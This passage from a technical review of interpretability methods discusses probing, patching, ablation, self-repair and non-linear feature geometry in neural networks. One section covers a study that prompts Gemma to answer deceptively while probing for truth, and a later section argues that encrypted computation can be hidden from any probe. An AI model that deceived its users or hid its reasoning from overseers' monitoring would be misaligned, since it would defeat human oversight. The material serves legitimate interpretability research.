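| Output | p from the x = 1 run into the x = 0 run | p from the x = 0 run into the x = 1 run |
|---|---|---|
| max(p, q) | changes from 0 to 1 | stays at 1 |
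| min(p, q) | stays at 0 | changes from 1 to 0 |

In the first network, p is enough to produce a 1 but isn't needed, because q is also enough. In the second, p is needed but isn't enough. A researcher who patches in only one direction would conclude that p matters in one network and does nothing in the other. Joshi and colleagues therefore endorse earlier advice to patch in both directions.

Barez and colleagues turn the two notions into scores for a set of components S and a behaviour measured by M:

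necessity = 1 - (average M with S ablated) / (average M in the intact network)

sufficiency = (average M with everything outside S ablated) / (average M in the intact network)

This is a stricter notion of sufficiency than the one a patch tests. Patching a in the toy network was sufficient to change the output, but only because b was still there. With b set to zero, the network outputs a, which is the right answer only half the time. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers rarely find a small set of components that is both necessary and sufficient, and a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

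### Erasing what a probe has found

The most direct way to test whether a network uses the information a probe detects is to remove that information. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Yanai Elazar and colleagues did this with BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. To remove a property such as part of speech from BERT's activations, they trained a linear probe for it, projected out the probe's direction, and repeated the process with new probes on what was left. They then passed the result to the layer that predicts the word and measured how much the predictions changed. They found that high probe accuracy for a property did not mean that BERT used it to predict words.

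The method gives the right answer for c when applied to the first layer of the toy network, because projecting out (0, 0, 1) there never changes the output.

This method can go wrong in the second layer, where a XOR b lies along the direction (1, -2). Projecting out this direction makes the output 0 for every input and leaves the following activations.

| a, b | (u1, u2) before | (u1, u2) after | a XOR b |
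|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.4) | 1 |
| 1, 1 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 |

The network clearly used what we removed, but the erasure was incomplete. The three remaining points are still distinct, so a nonlinear probe can recover a XOR b perfectly. A second linear probe can still reach 75% by separating (2, 1) from the rest. Projecting out its direction as well would complete the erasure, but it would also delete everything else in the layer.

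Real networks have both problems. If behaviour gets worse after an erasure, the cause may be damage to another property that shared the direction. If behaviour stays the same, the network may have another copy of the information or another way to reach the answer. Barez and colleagues stress that unchanged performance does not show that the information is unused.

### Where decoding and use come apart

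In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested whether models with better probe scores for grammar also handle grammar better, as one might expect if models relied on the structures that probes detect. They studied 32 open models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of linear probe to recover a sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it grammatically depends on. They measured behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in a pair are nearly identical, but only one is grammatical, and the model is right if it assigns that one the higher probability.

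Probe accuracy barely predicted which models did well. For the best-known of the three probes, a model whose trees were 10 percentage points more accurate scored about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP, a relationship that was not statistically significant (p = 0.117). The other two probes did no better. Across all three probes, accuracy was significantly related to only one of the benchmark's 13 grammatical phenomena, the agreement of words like "herself" with the noun they refer to. Even that result is doubtful, because a control probe trained to recover similarities between words without regard to context also predicted one of the grammatical tests.

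Agarwal and colleagues then compared the probe with the model on individual sentences. In a test of subject–verb agreement, for example, the link between the subject and its verb should matter. On three of four difficult tests, and for most models, the probe's success at finding the relevant link matched the model's success on the sentence pair only 40–60% of the time.

This is evidence against using a probe's score as a stand-in for grammatical ability, but weaker evidence about what any one model uses, because Agarwal and colleagues didn't intervene on the models. The models also differ in many other ways that could hide a relationship, and a modest one would be easy to miss with only 32 models.

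Intervening gives a sharper answer when researchers know what the intermediate steps ought to be. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers on such a task. The input gives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and the network must output that digit of N written in base B:

answer = floor(N / B^D) mod B

For N = 100, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient 100/16 is 6.25, so the answer is 6. Three networks with different random starting weights averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases that were not in the training data.

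Linear probes recovered the value at every step the formula suggests. At the token for D, they recovered B^D almost perfectly (R² = 1.00, where 1 means that the probe explains all the variance) and both N/B^D and its rounded-down value very well (0.96). The final answer appeared late, at the positions where the network writes its output (0.94). A linear model given only the raw values of N, B and D did much worse (R² between 0.25 and 0.50). These results suggest that the network computes the quotient at the D token and sends it to the output, but they don't prove it.

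Darade and Thorat tested this with a version of path patching, which intervenes on a connection instead of a whole component. They changed only what the output positions read from the D token. If the D token sends the quotient, then substituting what it sends when N is 200 into the run above should change the answer from 6 to 12. Substitutions from runs with a different N or a different B never changed the answer. When the runs differed only in D, the networks gave the other run's answer 99.84% of the time. The output positions were therefore reading the digit position from this token, not the quotient.

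The probes also did surprisingly well on untrained networks with random weights, in some cases nearly as well as on trained ones. The D token comes after N and B in the prompt, so attention mixes information about all three at D whether or not any later computation uses it. It is still unclear how the output positions combine N, B and D. Darade and Thorat acknowledge that these positions might well compute a quotient themselves.

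The mismatch can also go the other way. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes in an image. The network divides the image into patches with one token each, and adds a CLS token that gathers information for the final prediction. It counted perfectly on training and test images. They took an image with two objects, A and B, made a second version without B, and copied token activations between the network's runs on the two images.

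In the early layers, copying B's token into the one-object run changed the prediction from 1 to 2, as one would expect. Surprisingly, in the middle layers, copying the token for A, which is present in both images, from the two-object run into the one-object run also changed the prediction from 1 to 2, and copying it in the other direction changed 2 to 1. So by then A's token carried some information about the rest of the image. Yet linear probes did poorly at reading the total count from object tokens in these layers. In the final layers, the probes were over 90% accurate on the object tokens, but patching those tokens no longer changed the prediction. Probes could read the count from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching it changed the prediction only in the final layers.

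The late object tokens clearly hold information that the network doesn't use, because by then it has already moved what it needs into the CLS token. The middle-layer results are harder to interpret. When Huang and Chang patched a token from a three-object image into a copy of the image that contained only that object, the prediction rose from 1 to 2 but never reached 3. The tokens seem to carry partial information about the count, which a probe for the exact total would not detect. So "causal but not decodable" may only mean that the probe was trained to predict the wrong property. Patching the CLS token in the middle layers leaves the object tokens unchanged, so later attention can copy the original count back into it. Huang and Chang suggest a similar interpretation, which they call preliminary. They checked the pattern on 20 pairs of images, using one trained network.

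### Which parts of a probe's direction matter

A direction can affect a model's behaviour even if much of it has no effect. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that separates true from false statements in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer deceptively and recorded whether it replied "True" or "False". The probe had an AUROC of 0.98. Ablating its direction changed the model's answer on 18.1% of statements, so the model uses something along this direction.

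They then used a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds an activation from a large dictionary of learned directions, to split the layer's activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to a tiny change in the feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Next they ablated groups of 16 features.

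| Features ablated | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| On both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Strongest response to a tiny change | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features best aligned with the probe shifted its output three times as much as the features on both lists, but changed half as many of the model's answers. So we can't tell from the probe's weights which features the model uses.

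The first row makes the gap between probe and model look smaller than the paper's title suggests. A feature's contribution to the probe's reading is its alignment multiplied by its activation, so alignment alone doesn't measure it. Tiwari and colleagues used both to find the 16 features that shifted the reading most, and these also changed the most answers. The experiment covers one layer of one model, and its effects were mostly in one direction. In a sample of 800 statements, ablating the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way, without making the model more accurate.

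Changes in behaviour are easier to interpret when a study includes tasks that should not be affected. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) subtracted the average representation of images from that of text in models trained on both. They then ablated the resulting direction while the models solved text-only problems. In one model, Chameleon-7B, accuracy fell by 27.6 percentage points on a navigation task but rose by 5.6 on logical expressions. Ablating any of 101 random directions did not have a comparable effect.

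Two other models, BAGEL and Janus-Pro, have separate pathways for understanding images and generating them. Probes could decode spatial information from the understanding pathway, but ablating directions there damaged performance in general, not spatial reasoning in particular. In the generation pathway, ablating a single direction hurt spatial tasks more than logical ones, by 16.8 points in BAGEL and 8.0 in Janus-Pro. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the generation pathway carries the spatial information that matters. The result for the understanding pathway is less conclusive. Its spatial information overlaps with information the model needs for other tasks, so the ablation can't show whether the model was using the spatial part.

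### States the network never produces

All of these tests assume that a changed activation is still a meaningful input to the later layers. In the toy network's second layer, u2 is 1 only when u1 is 2. If we zero u1 on the input (1, 1), the layer contains (0, 1) and the output is -2. No input produces that state or that output, so we learn only how the last step responds to an impossible state, which isn't what we wanted to test.

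Resampling does not always solve the problem, because values that each occur normally may never occur together. For example, u1 is 0 whenever a and b are both 0, but copying that 0 into the run on (1, 1) produces the same impossible combination.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the usual ablations are uncontrolled doses of a single treatment. They paired true statements with false ones that differed only in the fact asserted, and asked four language models for a verdict. Suppose a neuron's activation is a on one statement and a' on its partner, and let m be the midpoint. Replacing the activation with a value v is then a dose of

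λ = 2(m - v) / (a' - a).

The original activation corresponds to λ = 1, the midpoint to 0, and the partner's activation to -1.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner, with a mean of 5. Setting it to zero gives the later layers an extreme version of "false" in both cases, instead of just removing the information. On the true statement, zero is a dose of -5, far beyond what a false statement would produce. On the false statement, it is a dose of +5, which makes the original signal five times as strong. Mean ablation is a dose of 0 on both statements. Resampling gives a dose of +1 if the other input has the same answer and -1 if it doesn't.

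Ahmad and colleagues recommend choosing the dose deliberately and measuring the response at several points between -1 and 1, where natural activations lie. Other researchers check whether an intervention has damaged the model generally. Tiwari and colleagues interpreted an ablation only if the model still answered "True" or "False", which it always did. Zhang and colleagues compared their direction with random ones that removed an equal amount of the activation. In Chameleon-7B, removing the random directions barely changed the gap between spatial and logical tasks, while removing theirs widened it by 15.2 points. Darade and Thorat located an important connection by blocking it, but blocking it could have put the network in an unnatural state, so they used patching to find out what the connection carried.

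### Backups and masking

A harder problem is that a network can keep working after it loses a component it was using. The standard example is GPT-2 small completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, help write the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scores the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one, and that ablating all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight other heads make up for the loss. Ablating the name movers and these backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

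Researchers call this self-repair. It is a case of masking, in which each of several causes hides the importance of the others. In the earlier example with max(p, q), when x is 1, ablating either p or q alone doesn't change the output, but ablating both does. Someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither was used.

A backup can be even harder to find if it is inactive in the intact network. Let x be zero or positive, and consider three components whose sum is the output:

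p = x

q = ReLU(x - p)

n = ReLU(-x)

In the intact network, q and n are zero on every input. Ablating either has no effect, and a small increase in either would raise the output by the same amount. But if we set p to zero, q becomes x and the output does not change, while n stays at zero. So q is a complete backup for p, and n is useless. Gong and colleagues prove more generally that measuring a component's activation, its ablation effect and the output's sensitivity to it, all in the intact network, can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

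Their remedy, conditional co-ablation, is to measure each candidate twice. Given a set S of components already known to matter, they compute

growth(u) = (size of the effect of ablating u after removing S) - (size of the effect of ablating u in the intact network).

For the example above, with S containing only p, the growth is positive for q and zero for n. In GPT-2 small, ranking the other 141 heads by growth identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not only on the amount of damage. They also removed the name movers while freezing the heads their method had selected, so that the outputs of those heads could not change in response.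 The margin then dropped sharply, which is good evidence that these heads do the repair.

Ahmad and colleagues offer a different explanation of self-repair. In their view, many of the components that appear to step in were active all along and were pushing against the answer. Removing the main component only releases that opposition. Within the natural range of doses, they describe each later component's contribution to the verdict as a straight line:

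contribution(λ) = own + γλ

They call a component with a negative γ a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the main signal falls. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, one neuron's contribution was -2.1 in the intact model and rose to +3.9 as they suppressed and then reversed the main signal. Across the four models, 68 of 81 candidate directions had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. In GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

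If a component switched on only after a failure, its response should stay flat at first and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the responses at doses of 1, 0 and -1 and used them to predict the responses at the doses in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. This supports a gradual response, although other smooth curves might fit as well. Beyond -1, the response levels off.

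The two explanations are more compatible than they sound. In the three-component example, q is a dormant backup that does nothing in the intact network, yet it rises in exact proportion as we lower p from x to zero, so its response is also a straight line with a negative slope. The explanations differ on whether such components do anything before the ablation, and the answer may vary from one component to another. Ablating an active counterweight in the intact model can reveal it, because the right answer should become more likely, but this test cannot reveal a dormant backup.

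The weights can also help. For example, q subtracts p, which shows that q is a backup. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely each later component's input weights aligned with what the main neuron writes. This alignment correlated with the size of γ in all four models, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82, but did not predict its sign.

### Causes that nobody has looked for

Researchers have to choose a target before they can intervene on it. Conditional co-ablation finds backups for a set of components that the researcher already knows about, and patching along a probe's direction tests only the property that the probe was trained to detect. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same, so the difference goes unnoticed until somebody brings a magnet.

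Testing all combinations of components is not a practical solution. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Even testing every triple would not cover the full set of name movers and backups, which has more than three heads.

A sufficiency test ablates everything outside the set of components the researcher has found, which gives at least some idea of how much that set is missing. Darade and Thorat searched their networks for the attention connections that mattered, kept about a fifth of the candidates, and blocked the rest. Accuracy fell from 99.83% to 93.40%, so the connections they kept accounted for most but not quite all of the behaviour. In the models Ahmad and colleagues studied, the main neurons accounted for much less. Giving the one or two most important neurons in each model the activations they had for the opposite statement removed 53–57%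 of the model's preference for the right verdict.

Even a perfect sufficiency score does not show that the search found everything. In the network that outputs max(p, q), p alone fully reproduces the behaviour, so a researcher who stopped there would miss q.

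## Information that linear probes miss or underrate

Researchers usually choose what to patch or ablate by using a linear probe or finding the directions along which activations vary most. Both methods work best for features that lie along one direction and account for much of the variation, but networks also rely on features that do neither.

### Days on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues searched two language models for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation of its coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that are never active together. A feature made of independent latitudes and longitudes would be reducible, as would one with a separate direction for each dog breed, if a word names only one breed at a time. A circle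 is irreducible because, however it is rotated, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

They found the days of the week and the months of the year in calendar order around circles, in both GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. If the days have numbers d from 0 (Monday) to 6 (Sunday), the idealised positions are

circle(d) = (cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)).

These seven points lie on a circle, but a researcher could not tell that from any of the following linear probe scores. A probe with one output per day would classify the points perfectly, just as it would if each day had its own direction. Projecting onto Monday's direction, for example, gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and a negative number for the other four days. A linear probe that predicts the day's number does worse, with an R² of 0.66, because Sunday (6) is next to Monday (0) on the circle. For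 the label "Monday, Wednesday or Friday", the best linear probe is right about five days out of seven, since a straight line can only cut a circle into two arcs.

Engels and colleagues therefore trained a "circular probe", a linear map from the activations to circle(d). To avoid overfitting, they used only the first five principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. They then gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", moved the activation's position on the circle to that of another day, and replaced everything else in the activation with its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as effectively as copying in the whole activation for the other day. When they also tried positions inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

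GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, about as many as it would get by guessing.

Even when a model answers calendar questions correctly, a probe that reads the day from a circle in its activations doesn't show that the model calculates with that circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition. Asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 to February. Small networks trained on modular addition instead use rotation, which would mean two-sevenths of a turn to find the day two days after Monday. When the researchers copied the part of Llama's activation that holds the result into an ordinary addition prompt, the model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases (counting a variant in which it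 said 114 instead of 14) and never answered with a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but they produced different numbers after the copying, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a number from 1 to 12.

The answer starts to appear at layer 18, but probes could not reliably find a circle for it until layers 22 to 25. The two studies are compatible because the model uses the circle to identify the month in the question, then does the sum in another format.

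### Between Monday and Tuesday

If a curve passes through seven points, one for each day of the week, positions between the points may also have meaning. In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" moved the activation towards Tuesday and "very early on Monday" moved it towards Sunday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that when one steers along a fitted curve, distances along the curve match distances between the model's predictions.

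Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the assumption, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, by moving activations around the weekday ring in equal steps. When they did this at layer 28, close to the output, the model's predictions changed fairly smoothly. At layer 2, the predictions hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days, so the later layers treated the ring more like seven separate states.

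The model represents the time of day almost entirely outside the plane of the weekday ring. Across prompts that gave a time and a weekday, 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside that plane. Clock times moved activations by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, where neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved them about as far. Gupta and colleagues also had the model predict the hour at which a train leaves. Pushing the weekday's activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along a direction outside the ring made it 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on the sign of the push.

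With sentences that were uncertain between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations moved towards the centre of the ring as the odds became more even. They stayed roughly in line with one of the days, so they didn't fill the gaps between days either. In ordinary web text, the preceding words mostly shifted all seven days by the same amount. Once Gupta and colleagues subtracted that shift, seven distinct clusters remained.

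Days are discrete, so the same tests might turn out differently for colours or dates. The step-like response is also partly due to changes in the model's scores for weekday names, although it persisted in a weaker form when those names were excluded. The steering result for time of day is harder to dismiss. A researcher who examined only the weekday plane would conclude that the model barely tracks the hour, even though the hour was the largest source of variation in the activations.

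### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three language models add numbers below 100. They propose that a model's activation for a number a is approximately C B(a), where B(a) is the list

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100,

and the matrix C places these nine values in activation space. One period alone would give an ordinary helix, which goes round a circle while moving along a line.

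A linear probe for the number would succeed, because a is on the list, but its success would suggest a number line and wouldn't reveal the circles. The circles separate neighbouring numbers better than a line does. The numbers 27 and 28 are only a hundredth of the line's length apart, but they are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2 and 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 10. Circles are also convenient for addition, because adding two numbers adds their angles. With period 10, 27 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. These add up to 432 degrees, which is the same as 72, the angle for a last digit of 2.

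To test whether the models use this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a prompt with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation with the helix approximation of the right number's activation. They measured how much this raised the right answer's score and compared the helix with other approximations.

| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Circles without the line | First nine principal components | Polynomial |
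|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a - 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |

Leaving the straight line out of the helix made very little difference to the results. The component that makes probe evidence for a number line look convincing therefore contributes little to addition, although the circle with period 100 also carries rough information about size. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the good results aren't just due to having nine adjustable terms. For multiplication and division, the principal components did better than the helix, which suggests that the activations contain further structure that these tasks use.

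Number vectors can show a periodic pattern even when the remainder after dividing by the period is hard to recover from them. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compares the strength of this pattern at periods 2, 5 and 10 with how well a probe recovers the remainder. Quite different models have similar periodic patterns. But in an LSTM, an older recurrent design, numbers with the same remainder are so widely scattered that the groups overlap. The probe's poor performance there reflects a real difficulty in recovering the remainder, which the periodic pattern alone does not reveal.

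### Counting characters along a curve

In a study of line breaks, a successful probe gave a misleading picture of the model's internal representation. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, yet it has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and work out whether the next word will fit.

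After layer 1, a linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. But when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. The probe succeeds because the curve rises fairly steadily along one direction. Even an R² of 0.985 would still leave a typical error of about five characters if the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150. Classifiers with a separate output for each count also had a typical error of five, so at least some of the imprecision is probably in the representation itself.

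A straight line would be a poor way for the model to represent 150 values. To keep them distinguishable, the activation for the largest value would have to be far longer than the one for the smallest, and transformers rescale activations in a way that shrinks such differences. Activations on a curve can have similar lengths and still be far apart.

The other reason to represent the count in several dimensions is that the model has to compare it with the line width. An attention head scores a pair of positions by transforming their vectors and taking a dot product. If the count and the width were single numbers, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing with no natural threshold. In several dimensions, a head can rotate one curve relative to the other so that a count of, say, 45 lines up with a width of 50. The score then peaks shortly before the end of the line,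 whatever its width. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this. Probe directions for count and width had a cosine similarity of at most 0.25 in the residual stream, and almost 1 after one such head transformed them.

Ablating the six-dimensional count subspace had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long, replacing the activation in just those six dimensions with the average for other counts was enough to change whether the model started a new line or continued with the word "aluminum".

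Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand the behaviour with probes and patching alone and made little progress. They write that, in hindsight, they had trained probes for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. They found the right quantities with a learned dictionary of features.

### Memory stored by size

All of these codes lie in a plane or some other linear subspace, even if the values trace a curve within it, so they are compatible with a linear representation hypothesis that allows subspaces as well as directions. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a code that is incompatible with this hypothesis. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and store everything in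 one vector, to memorise and repeat up to nine random symbols.

As expected, large networks stored each position in the sequence in its own subspace, and swapping the contents of one position's subspace between two runs changed the symbol at that position. This swap never worked in the smallest networks, even though they repeated 95–97% of sequences perfectly, because they stored every position along the same directions at different scales.

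Decimal numbers work in a similar way. The number 0.472 holds three digits on a single axis. With random digits, a linear probe on that axis would have an R² of 0.99 for the first digit, 0.01 for the second and 0.0001 for the third, even though the number determines all three exactly. One can still edit a single digit. Adding 3 × 0.001 changes the last one from 2 to 5. Csordás and colleagues used the same idea to replace symbol A with symbol B at position j, by adding

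scale(j) × (vector for B - vector for A)

to the network's state, where they fitted the vectors and scales to the trained network.

| Number of units | One subspace per position | One subspace per pair of neighbouring symbols | Scaled difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

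The percentages are how often each intervention produced the intended sequence. In the smallest networks, the scaled difference is the only description that works at all. In the large networks, other descriptions work too, so the table doesn't show which one is correct. Even the large networks were small, and the task was artificial. The results show that the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis can fail, but they provide little evidence of how often it fails in language models.

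### Features with little variance

An analysis can miss a linearly represented feature because the feature accounts for little of the variation in the activations. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a four-layer network to compute two features of a list of 32 bits. The easy feature was the value of a particular bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The network learned both perfectly, including on new inputs.

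They then measured how much of a layer's variation each feature explained, by using the feature's value to predict the whole activation with linear regression:

R² = 1 - (average squared error of the prediction) / (total variance of the activations)

In the last layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%, even though both are used in the same way there, each determining one output through a linear readout. A linear probe with the right labels would find either feature.

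Methods that rank directions by variance can miss features that account for little of it. Suppose a layer encodes an easy feature as 3 or -3 on one axis and a hard feature as 1 or -1 on another. The easy axis has 90% of the variance and becomes the first principal component. In a network trained on both kinds of feature, the first two principal components preserved the easy feature perfectly but left accuracy on the hard one at chance. Recovering the hard feature took at least four components. Adding more easy features to the task pushed the hard one into still later components.

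A feature with low variance could still be important. Shifting activations along either feature's direction could reverse the network's answers for that feature without affecting its answers for the other, and the hard feature needed a smaller shift.

The imbalance can also affect a probe whose labels don't isolate one property. Lampinen and colleagues trained classifiers on the activations to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were strong predictors, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. This matters in practice because labels for real text usually correlate with several properties.

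The order of learning is part of the cause. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, and the variance due to that feature kept growing while the network learned the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap in variance but did not close it.

The remaining cause is that a network can encode a nonlinear feature in several inequivalent ways. In the second layer of the toy network from the earlier sections, with neurons u1 and u2, a XOR b explains only 9% of the variance, although the output depends on nothing else. In the alternative design, with neurons v1 and v2, it explains 33%. The rest of the variance comes from other information about a and b that each design happens to preserve. Lampinen and colleagues accounted for this by counting the variance due to any pattern in the four relevant bits. When they also trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared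 and in some cases slightly reversed.

Networks that compute the same function with different codes can look dissimilar under representational similarity analysis, a common way to compare networks with each other or with brains. The method computes the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs in each system, then correlates the two lists of distances. For the four combinations of a and b, the correlation between the u layer and the v layer is about -0.9, even though the two networks give identical answers. Similarly, two trained networks that had learned the same kind of hard feature could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that had learned only easy features.

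Regression has the same weakness when researchers score a model by how much variance in brain activity it predicts. Lampinen and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that if brains also represent simple features more strongly, a model could explain most of the variance but still miss the most interesting signals.

The bias towards easy features isn't universal. Some image classifiers represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn, and a common training setup that combined the Adam optimiser with dropout slightly favoured hard features. Frequency also had an effect, with features present in 10% of inputs explaining less variance than equally difficult ones present in half. Lampinen and colleagues point out in *Representation biases* that researchers can't solve the problem by ignoring variance. In the network with two outputs, all but two dimensions of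 the last layer have no effect on behaviour, so giving every dimension equal weight would mostly amplify noise.

### Computing on encrypted states

*Representation biases* uses homomorphic encryption to illustrate how far a network's computation can be from anything a probe could read. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on encrypted data without decrypting it.

The RSA cipher in its simplest form lets someone multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. With a toy key, a number m is encrypted by computing m³ and keeping the remainder after division by 33. The numbers 2 and 4 become 8 and 31. Multiplying these gives 248, which leaves a remainder of 17, and 17 is the encryption of 8. Whoever did the multiplication got the encrypted answer without seeing 2, 4 or 8. A lookup table can break the code when the key is this small, but there is no known practical way to break it with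 a key of more than 600 digits. In 2009 the cryptographer Craig Gentry described a scheme that supports both addition and multiplication, and therefore any calculation built from them.

Any computation, such as parsing a sentence or planning a route, can be carried out on encrypted states, so that each step produces an encrypted version of what the original computation would have produced. The states contain the information and every step depends on it, but no feasible probe could extract it without the key. Systematic computation therefore does not require states in a readable format. This is also true of systems that combine parts into wholes. Such a system can process an encrypted sentence according to its structure even if the encrypted sentence contains nothing recognisable as its encrypted words.

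Homomorphic encryption shows that computation can be hidden from probes, so no series of failed probes, however flexible the probes, can prove that a network isn't computing something. It gives less reason to expect hidden computation in practice. If people can read an encrypted network's answers, the network must decrypt them somewhere, so its weights must contain the means of decryption. Homomorphic encryption is also too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar inefficiencies may lead brains and trained networks to use simpler formats.

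They also note that separately trained systems often end up with similar representations, which would be surprising if any format would work. One explanation is that limits on efficiency, behaviour and learning leave few good ways to represent information. Their less optimistic explanation is that the easiest features dominate every system's representations, so researchers comparing systems find agreement on those features and overlook the rest.

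### Why readable codes arise

One explanation is based on the architecture. If a later component reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation h with a fixed vector w, any part of h orthogonal to w has no effect on the result. Any information the component gets about the feature must therefore lie along w in every context. Saurez and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem about transformers, whose attention heads and output layer pass information through linear maps.

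The theorem is weaker than it seems because it covers only features that meet its definition of "communicable", which already requires that a linear map can recover the feature. It explains why features that a network reads linearly have linear codes, but it doesn't predict which features those will be.

The theory also predicts that a word such as "France" should supply the direction for texts that only allude to France. Saurez and colleagues tested this in Llama 3 8B by comparing words with indirect descriptions. On four datasets, a word's activation matched descriptions of the same thing more closely than descriptions of other things in 86–98% of attention heads.

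Another explanation starts from the training text, and accounts for circles as well as lines. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, observe that how often two months appear together depends only on how far apart they are in the year. Word-embedding models in effect compress a table of such co-occurrence statistics. Let m(i - j) be the entry for months i and j. Multiplying the table by a wave with a period of one year gives back the same wave, only larger or smaller:

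(the sum over j of m(i - j) cos(2πj/12)) = λ cos(2πi/12)

Sine and cosine waves over the months are both eigenvectors of the months' co-occurrence matrix. Compression keeps the patterns with the largest eigenvalues, and if nearby months appear together most often, the slowest waves come first. The vector for month i then contains cos(2πi/12) and sin(2πi/12), which puts the months on a circle. Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. The predictions also match the geometry in large language models. The circle survives even after deleting every sentence that mentions two months, which Karkada and colleagues attribute to an underlying variable that also shapes the rest of the statistics.

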